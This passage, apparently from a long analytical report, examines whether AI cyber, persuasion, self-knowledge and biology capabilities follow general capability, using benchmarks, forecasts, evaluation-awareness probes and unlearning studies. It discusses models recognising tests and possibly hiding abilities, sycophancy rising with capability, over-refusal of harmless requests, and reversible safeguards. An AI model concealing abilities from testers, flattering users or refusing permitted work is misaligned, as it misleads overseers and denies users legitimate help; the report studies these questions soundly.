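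We can convert that miss into months because the method has the logit of the score rise linearly over time. The higher forecast rose from 66% in January 2026 to 90% in December, which puts a score of 82% around July. Cybench scores were therefore about six months ahead of that forecast.

Anthropic gave selected partners its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that Mythos was the first model to complete every Cybench task. Pimpale and colleagues' 95% interval for when a model would reach 90% on the benchmark was April 2026 to April 2029, so progress was at or beyond the fast end of what they thought plausible.

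### Why the forecasts were too low

Human forecasters made a similar mistake. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their AI careers, predicted the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The table sets their median forecasts beside those of Pimpale and colleagues:

| Benchmark | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 66% | 82% |
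| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 87% | 81% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | – | 73% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | – | 41% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; experts score 1) | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The survey's median forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench, its largest error in percentage points. Epoch AI suggests two reasons, based on the few dozen people who explained their forecasts. Some expected the benchmark to be hard and did not extrapolate its past trend. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores because of the scrutiny they would attract. Neither mistake was about whether cyber ability follows general capability.

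A forecast that goes through general capability can fail for more than one reason. On the logit scale, the error divides into two parts:

forecast error = e × (actual general rating − predicted general rating) + remainder

One part of the forecast error comes from failing to foresee how fast general capability would rise. This error would occur even if the general factor predicted hacking scores perfectly. The rest reflects any cyber-specific ability, as well as better tools, longer running times and chance.

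The direct way to separate the two parts is to put the newer models' actual ratings into the original curve. The other benchmarks offer an indirect check, because if models had improved faster than expected in general, all the forecasts should have been too low. Instead, the survey's forecasts were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and RE-Bench and too high on SWE-bench. SWE-bench is weak evidence, because all the models Epoch had run had together solved only 87% of its problems, which left little room for scores to beat the forecast. General progress probably explains some of the Cybench miss, but it doesn't explain why that miss was so much larger than the others.

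I suspect better tools explain much of the rest. An AI agent is a language model plus tools, the software that lets it run commands and check its work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench with the simple tools Pimpale and colleagues used and 62% with the best public ones. Their two forecasts were 33 points apart for SWE-bench but only 11 for Cybench, which they attribute to how little effort had gone into raising Cybench scores. Developers therefore had more room to raise those scores with better tools.

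Reasoning models had also only just appeared when Pimpale and colleagues made their forecasts. They fitted their curves mostly to older models and warned that their forecasts could be too low if models used much more computing power when answering. Scores on RE-Bench were also far above their forecast, which covered only lightly optimised agents.

### Cyber trends in 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measures cyber progress by the length of task a model can complete. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

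In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reported that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends.

General capability did not speed up in the same way, as Epoch's estimates of ECI growth stayed at 14 to 15 points a year. Suppose the two measures had a fixed relationship:

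log₂(cyber horizon) = a + b × ECI

If the ECI rises by 14 points a year and the cyber horizon doubles every 4.7 months, each doubling takes about 5.5 ECI points. As long as b stays the same, steady growth in the ECI should produce a steady doubling time. If cyber horizons jump above their trend and general capability doesn't, there must be a cyber-specific residual, meaning that models gained more cyber ability than their general improvement would predict.

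We can't directly compare growth in the ECI with growth in the cyber trend, because the ECI is measured in points and the cyber trend in hours. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the absolute slope of the ECI is meaningless, and that only a change in slope shows that progress has sped up or slowed down. A change in the cyber trend's slope is therefore more informative than the slope itself.

Even a bend in the trend could come from the choice of tasks, because human working time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for a model. If AISI's longest tasks are only slightly harder for a model than the medium-length ones, a small improvement in ability will produce a large jump in the model's time horizon. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, so the tasks were too easy to measure how far above the trend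 either model was.

The number of models is also small. The earlier trend looks reasonably stable, because the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of the earlier models is left out. But the evidence for a break in that trend comes from two models released at about the same time.

Acceleration over a longer period is even weaker evidence that cyber ability departs from general capability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, which found that these capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024. General capability also began to grow faster in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, so we would expect cyber ability to have done the same.

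AISI's cyber estimate is also similar to the trend for ordinary software tasks. Using data from METR, a research organisation that measures time horizons, AISI calculated that these horizons have doubled every 4.2 months on software tasks since late 2024. Including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only slightly, to 4.0 months.

### Is there a cyber-specific residual?

Epoch tried to measure the jump with a cyber version of the ECI, which combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the cyber trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (90% interval: 1 to 5 months).

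Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the cyber index is scaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. The index can show a sudden jump, but not whether cyber ability has grown faster than general capability over several years. The scaling also lets us convert the seven months into roughly 8 ECI points. For comparison, models with nearly the same ECI differed by almost 6 points on a single competition mathematics exam. An 8-point gap is more surprising in an index of many benchmarks, because the quirks of individual tests should partly cancel out.

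A model that is ahead of the cyber trend may also be ahead of the general trend, so its cyber lead alone doesn't establish a cyber residual. If Mythos Preview was three months ahead in general capability, only four months of its seven-month cyber lead would be specific to cyber. Selection may also exaggerate the lead. Epoch examined Mythos Preview because it already looked exceptional, and the most exceptional of many models usually owes part of its lead to chance.

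Comparing it with GPT-5.5 on the same tests gives a better idea of where the lead comes from. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, ran both models in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026):

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 57.2% | 40.7% | 38.1% | 21.4% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 65.6% | 70.5% | 48.4% | 39.3% |
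| PortBench (software) | 80.1% | 78.0% | 60.7% | 41.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 89.6% | 81.0% | 87.1% | 75.3% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 83.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 74.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 92.9% | 95.5% | 90.9% | 91.4% |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are fairly close on the software and science tests. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview leads by more than 16 points. But it trails by 5 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hard capture-the-flag challenges. If Mythos Preview has an unusual strength, it seems to be in developing exploits rather than in hacking generally.

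Epoch reached a similar conclusion by separating exploit development from finding flaws. Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at developing exploits, but Epoch found no benchmark for finding flaws that could still distinguish the best models. Recorded serious flaws at 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 baseline in May 2026, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

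We can also use CAISI's table to compare hacking with ordinary programming. If we add DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose capture-the-flag score CAISI estimated from a subset of tasks, CTF-Archive-Diamond scores correlate at 0.97 with PortBench and 0.89 with GPQA Diamond. PortBench tests whether models can rewrite programs in another language, so we would expect a high correlation if hacking and programming share many skills. But with only five models, the 95% intervals are about 0.57 to 1.00 for PortBench and 0.04 to 0.99 for GPQA Diamond, so we can't conclude that programming is the better predictor.

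Epoch notes that an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version released to partners in April was much stronger. Calculating a residual therefore requires general and cyber scores from the same version. Otherwise, progress between versions will look like cyber ability beyond what the model's general capability predicts.

### Harder tests later in 2026

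AISI and others built harder tests because these older ones had become too easy. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares the model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, it rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top difficulty tier.

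AISI's hardest test, Zero Energy, is a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to take over. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted route in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in December 2026, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the rate of progress since April 2026 "striking".

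On a pass-or-fail test of a long task, models can go from no successes to complete success even if the underlying ability improves steadily. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and failure at any one of them ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will complete the attack about 1% of the time, while one that succeeds 99% of the time will complete it about 82% of the time.

For the same reason, the Zero Energy results can't show whether the Astra models did better than expected from their general capability. That would require a curve relating general capability to success on the range, and all-or-nothing results from three models aren't enough to fit one. Irregular's graded scores are better suited for this, but they would need to cover many more models.

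The result doesn't show that the models could break into a well-defended company either. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI regards the result as a minimum, since better tools or larger budgets could improve performance.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

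A cyber residual could also show up in how many months open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, which users can access only through the developer. If hacking follows general capability, the lag should be about the same on cyber tests as it is overall. Measuring both lags in months avoids comparing hours with ECI points.

CAISI makes this comparison for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It uses a simple relative of the ECI formula:

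chance of solving a task = σ(model capability − task difficulty)

CAISI fitted this once to 15 benchmarks for overall capability and again to cyber benchmarks alone. AISI made its own cyber comparison in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and CAISI had earlier estimated the overall lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The lags in the table run from the release of the comparable closed model to that of the open one:

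| Open-weight model | Measure | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, cyber range | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
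| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, cyber range | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

Both models are two or three months closer to the leaders on short cyber tasks than they are overall. The advantage disappears on the cyber range, a simulated corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours to attack. AISI points out that a model might stall there because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan on track. The second weakness would hold it back on any long task, not just cyber ones.

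A two-month gap between domains is also small compared with the effect of choosing different benchmarks. V4 Pro looked about as capable as models released two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, but it was eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which are not public. CAISI's overall score for GLM-5.2 appears to include the cyber benchmarks, which would pull the overall and cyber lags closer together. Leading models come out only every month or two, so matching a model to the nearest one gives only a rough date.

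Open-weight models' lag on cyber tasks has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for those released between January and September 2025. Their general capability may have been catching up as well, so this doesn't show that open-weight developers are specialising in hacking. AISI warns that the newer figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

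The next leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, came out in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. On the same simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and GLM-5.2 completed 11. Kimi K3 also scored higher on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, so the two models rank in the same order on hacking as on general benchmarks. However, GLM-5.2 scored higher on the virology test discussed earlier.

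Kimi K3 is still far behind the leading American models on ExploitBench, where they averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But its 93.5% on GPQA Diamond is only two points below GPT-5.5's score. Comparing the two benchmarks may overstate Kimi K3's cyber-specific weakness, because GPQA Diamond is nearly saturated and models with similar scores on it can still differ widely in general capability. Kimi K3's overall cyber estimate also comes from ExploitBench alone, and a model that is weak at developing exploits may be less weak at other hacking tasks.

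## Do persuasion, self-knowledge and behavioural tendencies follow it?

Across a wide range of models, persuasiveness rises with size, but among leading models it depends more on how the developer trained them. The evidence on self-knowledge is mixed. Behavioural tendencies, such as flattering users or refusing harmful requests, aren't abilities, and they vary a lot in how closely they follow general capability.

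### Persuasion and model size

The best evidence on size comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models tried to persuade people to accept a set position on one of 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, between people who had such a conversation and a control group who did not.

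Across all the models, each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval: 1.07 to 2.13). To separate the effect of size from that of training, the researchers also gave the same chat training to freely downloadable models of different sizes, and among these each tenfold increase added 1.83 points. The largest of these models had about 5,000 times the compute of the smallest, so this trend implies a gap of nearly 7 points between them.

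Among models that developers had trained in their own ways, the estimate was only 0.32 points per tenfold increase, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The four newest comparisons show why it is so uncertain:

| Model | Estimated compute, relative to GPT-4o | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
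| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.1 |

The overall trend predicts that Grok-3 would be 1.7 points more persuasive than GPT-4o, but it was 2.7 points less persuasive than the newer version of GPT-4o. Range restriction explains part of this, because size can affect persuasiveness much less across a twelvefold difference in compute than across a 5,000-fold one.

The two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, even though they were the same size. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, a model would need about 160 times as much compute to gain that much from size alone. The same conversion works for the other methods that Hackenburg and colleagues tested:

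| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Newer training of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 160 times |
| Reward model, freely downloadable models | 2.32 | 29 times |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 28 times |
| Reward model, developers' own models | 0.63 | 2.5 times |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | 0.43 | 2 times |

These equivalents are rough. Allowing for the uncertainty in the slope, the first could be anywhere from about 40 to 1,900 times.

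The reward model was a second model, trained on earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, it picked the most promising of at least twelve candidate replies. This raised the persuasive effect of the small Llama 3.1-8B from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The underlying Llama model stayed the same, so its score on general benchmarks would not have changed, and a forecast based on that score would have missed the whole gain.

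The prompting result is weaker evidence against a general factor, because the models' ranking stays the same if a prompt makes every model more persuasive by a similar amount. The result does mean that two persuasion scores are comparable only if the testers used similar prompts.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of general capability. A developer's later training can improve a model's reasoning and knowledge as well as its persuasiveness, so a benchmark-based score might explain some of the gap between the two GPT-4o versions that compute cannot. Correlating the persuasion results with a score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index would show how much of the gap it explains.

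### AI systems against expert persuaders

The later paper *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled human persuaders. The models beat 56 elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. In a separate test with real money, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation to a charity by 21 pence out of a possible £1, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

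The researchers did not design the experiments to compare models of different general capability. They pooled the models for most of the results, and six models would be too few to estimate a correlation with any precision.

The experiments suggest that the models are so persuasive because they quickly write long messages with many checkable claims. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to a human pace and length, the models lost their advantage over coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variance in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

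Speed can't explain why larger models did better in the 2025 experiments, because small models also write quickly. Small models may have less relevant material to draw on, in which case general knowledge would help up to a point. Once a model can fill a conversation with plausible claims, further gains in mathematics or coding might add little to its persuasiveness.

Persuasion may also be more than one ability. Earlier work cited by the 2026 paper found that AI's effects on people's attitudes and on their behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that information-heavy conversations work well for changing attitudes but do less to produce political action. An analyst who tests only for attitude change could therefore miss a model that is unusually good at getting people to act.

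### Self-knowledge and recognising tests

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. It matters for safety because a model that can tell when it is being tested could behave differently during the test. The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues built in 2024, has seven task categories and more than 13,000 questions, according to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). In some of its tasks, a model must pick out text it wrote, or judge whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use.

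*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reused some of these tasks in a broader test of 18 models. Its overall score is the average across four areas: monitoring one's own thinking, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. More advanced models tended to do better, but the researchers concluded that awareness is a distinct capability, because models with similar Chatbot Arena ratings or GPQA Diamond scores could have very different awareness scores.

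The main example is DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, which had almost the same Arena rating but reportedly differed by 24.2 in overall awareness. That figure may be a percentage difference, which would make the gap about 12 to 16 points, or around two standard deviations. It can't be points on the full test, because all 18 scores lie between 45.8 and 66.1.

Even a gap of that size is compatible with a strong general factor. If awareness correlated with general capability at 0.8, about one in 50 pairs of equally capable models would differ in awareness by at least two standard deviations. The researchers also highlighted this pair because its gap was the largest, so it is weak evidence about the typical gap.

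The overall score also combines quite different tasks. One tests whether a model answers consistently when asked the same question ten times, such as what its favourite ice cream flavour is. Scores on this task tended to fall as overall awareness rose, as did scores on a task in which models list the facts they used to solve a problem. Consistency about personal preferences is hardly a dangerous ability, so a weak link between the overall score and general capability would not show that situational awareness is independent of general capability.

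Whether more capable models are also better calibrated depends heavily on how calibration is measured. A well-calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right, so its answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Ren and colleagues found that a pure measure of calibration had a correlation of only 0.20 with chat models' accuracy on MMLU. The Brier score, another common measure, had a correlation of 0.96, but it also rewards accuracy directly.

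*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) looked for signs inside models that they distinguish tests from ordinary use. It used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to try to separate test prompts from ordinary ones in part of the Situational Awareness Dataset. Across 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, the probes worked better on larger models.

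That trend is less certain than the title suggests. The researchers left out the Qwen models, which did not follow it. They also scored each model by its best layer, and larger models usually have more layers, which gives them more chances of a high score.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found that the internal signal of evaluation awareness did not rise consistently with model size. It scored how well a probe separated the two kinds of prompt, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the Gemma 2 family, the score fell from 0.76 for the 2-billion-parameter model to 0.59 for the 27-billion-parameter one. In Qwen 2.5, it peaked at 0.79 for a 3-billion-parameter model, and all three larger models scored lower. Neither study compared the signal with general capability, and a difference in internal activity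 doesn't show that a model would act on it.

### Ability and propensity

A model's propensity is what it tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. For example, a model that can identify a user's mistake may still agree with the user. Ren and colleagues' comparison of safety tests with general capability, the source of the earlier WMDP results, covers both abilities and propensities. The correlations below keep their original signs, so a positive number means more capable chat models tended to get safer scores.

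| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with general capability | Rank variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.822 | 68% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 | 66% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.668 | 45% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does less harm in text adventure games | −0.499 | 25% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite prompts written to defeat refusals | −0.314 | 10% |

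A negative correlation is as useful for prediction as a positive one of the same size, because the variance explained depends only on the correlation's square. Sycophancy had a correlation of −0.668 with general capability, so more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Knowing a model's general capability would reduce the typical error in predicting its sycophancy ranking by about 26%, compared with only about 5% for jailbreak resistance.

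Ren and colleagues call the MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy correlations low because they were looking for safety scores that rise with general capability, and these two fall as it rises. A correlation of −0.668 is still fairly strong for predicting a score from general capability.

With 26 models, the 95% interval for the sycophancy correlation would be about −0.84 to −0.38, and for the jailbreak resistance correlation about −0.63 to 0.08. So the sycophancy result is probably not due to chance, while the jailbreak result could be. The sycophancy correlation was almost the same among base models, at −0.656, which suggests that chat training was not its main cause. But all the models date from 2024 or earlier, and a developer that trained its best models to disagree with users could weaken or reverse the pattern.

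Small changes to a test can determine whether it measures general capability or a behavioural tendency. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions where the passage gives the answer and another where it doesn't. The first set is largely a reading test, and its scores correlated with general capability at 0.77. The second tests whether a model relies on a stereotype when it should say that it can't tell, and its scores correlated with general capability at −0.37. Both sets count as bias tests, so a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures.

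### Three factors in safety benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that do well on one safety benchmark also do well on others, as they would if safety were a single property. It covered eight benchmarks and 192 models. Item response theory uses the same formula as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but gives each question, instead of each benchmark, its own difficulty and slope. The researchers fitted the formula to each benchmark separately to estimate every model's level on that benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the eight levels for the 134 models with complete scores.

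One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They labelled the three factors as follows:

- Refusal strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also did so on SORRY-Bench (a correlation of 0.89). They also refused more harmless requests that merely looked dangerous.
- Truthfulness. This factor reflects TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should decline. It was almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness, at 0.01.
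- Contextual harm. This factor reflects AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, a health benchmark. It had a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

The evidence against a single safety factor is strong, because the one-factor model fits very badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32 when 0.10 or less is acceptable. The third factor is less certain. One version of parallel analysis supported three factors and another supported two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't clearly decide between two and three. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks that score answers by searching for set phrases, so the third factor may partly reflect how models word their refusals.

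By contrast, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives each model a single "safety ability" score, although it describes this as a summary of behaviour. A single score can be convenient, but on the eight benchmarks it would hide the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

The three-factor analysis did not include a general capability score, so it can't show which factors follow general capability. The earlier TruthfulQA result doesn't fill this gap. Even if truthfulness follows capability and refusal strictness is unrelated to truthfulness, refusal strictness could still be related to capability. If the correlation between truthfulness and general capability were exactly 0.81, refusal strictness could correlate with capability anywhere from about −0.58 to 0.59.

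A separate experiment in the same paper shows that refusal can easily change without any change in ability. The researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. On HarmBench, this raised the models' estimated refusal level by a median of 1.69, on a scale where the standard deviation among models is about 1. A single instruction can therefore move a model past most of the others on refusal.

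### Which results concern dangerous capability?

Persuasion is a dangerous capability because someone could use it for large-scale fraud or political manipulation. The ability to recognise tests becomes dangerous if a model uses it to hide what it can do. If either ability is only weakly related to general capability, that would be a reason to test it separately. The evidence suggests that this is true of persuasion among leading models, but the evidence on recognising tests is too inconsistent to support a conclusion.

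Sycophancy, jailbreak resistance and refusal strictness are behavioural tendencies, so we can't use their correlations with general capability, strong or weak, to judge whether the general factor predicts dangerous abilities such as hacking or virology. Knowledge of ethics is an ability but not a dangerous one. A model's MACHIAVELLI score depends on both ability and tendency, since gaining power in a game takes some skill as well as a tendency to seek it.

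Propensities still affect how much harm a model could do. Two models with the same knowledge of virology pose different risks if one reliably refuses to share it and the other shares it after a simple jailbreak. Propensities can also distort tests of ability, as when several Claude models refused the DNA screening task discussed earlier. An instruction or a habit of refusing can hide an ability but can't create one, so a low score on a hazard test is reassuring only if the testers know that the model performed as well as it could.

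## Can training change a dangerous capability but leave general capability alone?

Training can change a dangerous capability with little effect on general capability, at least when the dangerous capability depends on knowledge. Researchers have lowered models' scores on hazardous biology to near chance while general scores fell by only a point or two, and specialised training can raise one ability far above the rest. It is harder to show that a dangerous ability is gone, and hacking seems to differ from virology.

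### Why the correlation can break

The correlations between hazard scores and general capability come from models whose developers mostly did the same thing, which was to add data, computing power and better methods. That raises both kinds of score. An action aimed at one domain, such as removing virology papers from the training data, reaches the hazard score by a separate path:

more data and computing power → general score

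more data and computing power → hazard score

action on one domain → hazard score only

If no developer in the sample has used the third path, general capability may predict hazard scores very well, but we can't learn from the data what would happen if a developer did use it.

Suppose hazard scores correlate with general capability at r. The developers of a share q of the models then lower their hazard scores by D standard deviations, whatever the models' general capability. The overlap between the two scores stays the same but the hazard scores spread out more, so the new correlation is

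r' = r / √(1 + q(1 − q)D²)

Suppose general capability and hazard scores correlate at r = 0.9, and some developers train their models in a way that lowers the hazard score by two standard deviations (D = 2). If half the models are trained this way, the correlation falls to 0.64. If only one in forty is, the correlation falls only to 0.86, even though that model scores 30 points below the usual prediction on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points. Raising one model's hazard score by 30 points would lower the correlation by the same amount.

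### Unlearning

Unlearning is extra training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. Li and colleagues, who built WMDP, published a method called RMU alongside it in 2024. It works on a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it reads, and minimises the sum of two terms:

loss = forget term + α × retain term

The forget term pushes the activations for hazardous papers and code towards a large, fixed, random pattern, so the model's later layers receive little usable information. The retain term penalises any change in the activations for ordinary Wikipedia text. α sets the balance between the two terms.

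| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cyber | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Guessing scores 25% on all three tests. Counting only points above 25%, Yi-34B lost 89% of its biology score and 4% of its general score after unlearning. It still had a higher MMLU score than the original Mixtral, but its biology score was 44 points lower. Across the three original models, biology and MMLU scores correlate at 0.97. When we add the three unlearned versions, the correlation drops to 0.25. Three models are far too few to estimate a correlation, but the drop shows how easily the pattern can disappear when developers target one domain.

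RMU was less precise than it appears from the MMLU averages. It left the models' knowledge of college biology and computer science largely intact but removed much of what they knew about introductory virology and computer security. Virology and computer security are only two of MMLU's 57 subjects, so if all subjects counted equally, a 40-point fall in both would lower the average by 1.4 points. A general score can therefore stay almost the same even when training does a lot of damage to subjects close to the one it targets.

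Not every unlearning method removes hazardous knowledge while leaving general capability intact. Li and colleagues tried three other methods on Zephyr-7B, and one of them lowered the model's MMLU score by 13 points but its hazardous biology score by only 4. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the loss of general capability.

RMU affected more than the published questions. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release, and Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

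### Had the knowledge gone?

A model may score near chance because it has lost the knowledge or because it can't use knowledge it still has. Li and colleagues found some evidence that the knowledge was gone. Probes of the unlearned models' internal activity recovered the answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated attack that quickly got answers from the original Yi-34B produced only gibberish from the unlearned version, although they tried this on just one biology question and one cyber question. They also conceded that RMU, which changes only three layers, may hide knowledge more than remove it.

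Later work suggests that unlearning hides knowledge rather than removing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of safeguards that developers add after the main training, including unlearning, and found that researchers could consistently reverse them. Reversal took far less effort than teaching the same material to a model that had never seen it, which is hard to explain if the knowledge was gone.

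O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. A model that had lost only the facts could still have used that trick, but the unlearned models scored between 31% and 34%. They seem to have lost the ability to process such questions at all, although they may never have relied on answer length.

Hidden knowledge may be nearly as safe as missing knowledge when people can use a model only through its developer's website. But the low score is a much weaker guide to the hazard if anyone can download and modify the model.

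### Leaving hazardous text out of training

The alternative is never to teach the model the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. Their filter had two stages:

1. Search every document for terms from a list drawn up from 24,453 biology papers, and flag any document that contains at least two of them.
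2. Have a small classifier read the flagged documents and discard those that really concern hazardous biology.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded everything the first stage flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so differences between them should come from the content of that text. This makes the study much closer to a controlled experiment than any comparison of models from different companies.

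O'Brien and colleagues wrote a version of the test in which the model rates each possible answer separately, to stop it from exploiting cues such as answer length. The filtered models scored at chance on this version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model. The filtered models showed no observed loss on MMLU with its biology and virology subjects removed, or on three tests of common sense and reading. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training meant to restore the knowledge, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after training could resist.

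We would expect these results if shared training data is one reason hazard scores rise with general capability. At this scale, a model doesn't learn hazardous biology just by improving at everything else.

The main limitation is scale. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on the public WMDP biology test, so it had much less knowledge to remove than a leading model would. They also tested knowledge of facts, and they note that real biological risk may depend on other skills, such as using software tools or interpreting images.

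Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. On a set of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well when the prompt included a summary of the paper that contained the answer. Adding a second safeguard after training made them worse at this, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried.

O'Brien and colleagues also added deliberately false biology documents to the training data, expecting them to lower the hazard scores further, but additional training on these documents often raised the scores. The researchers suspect that familiarity with biology-style text helped the models exploit cues in the questions. A hazard score can apparently rise without the model learning anything true about the hazard.

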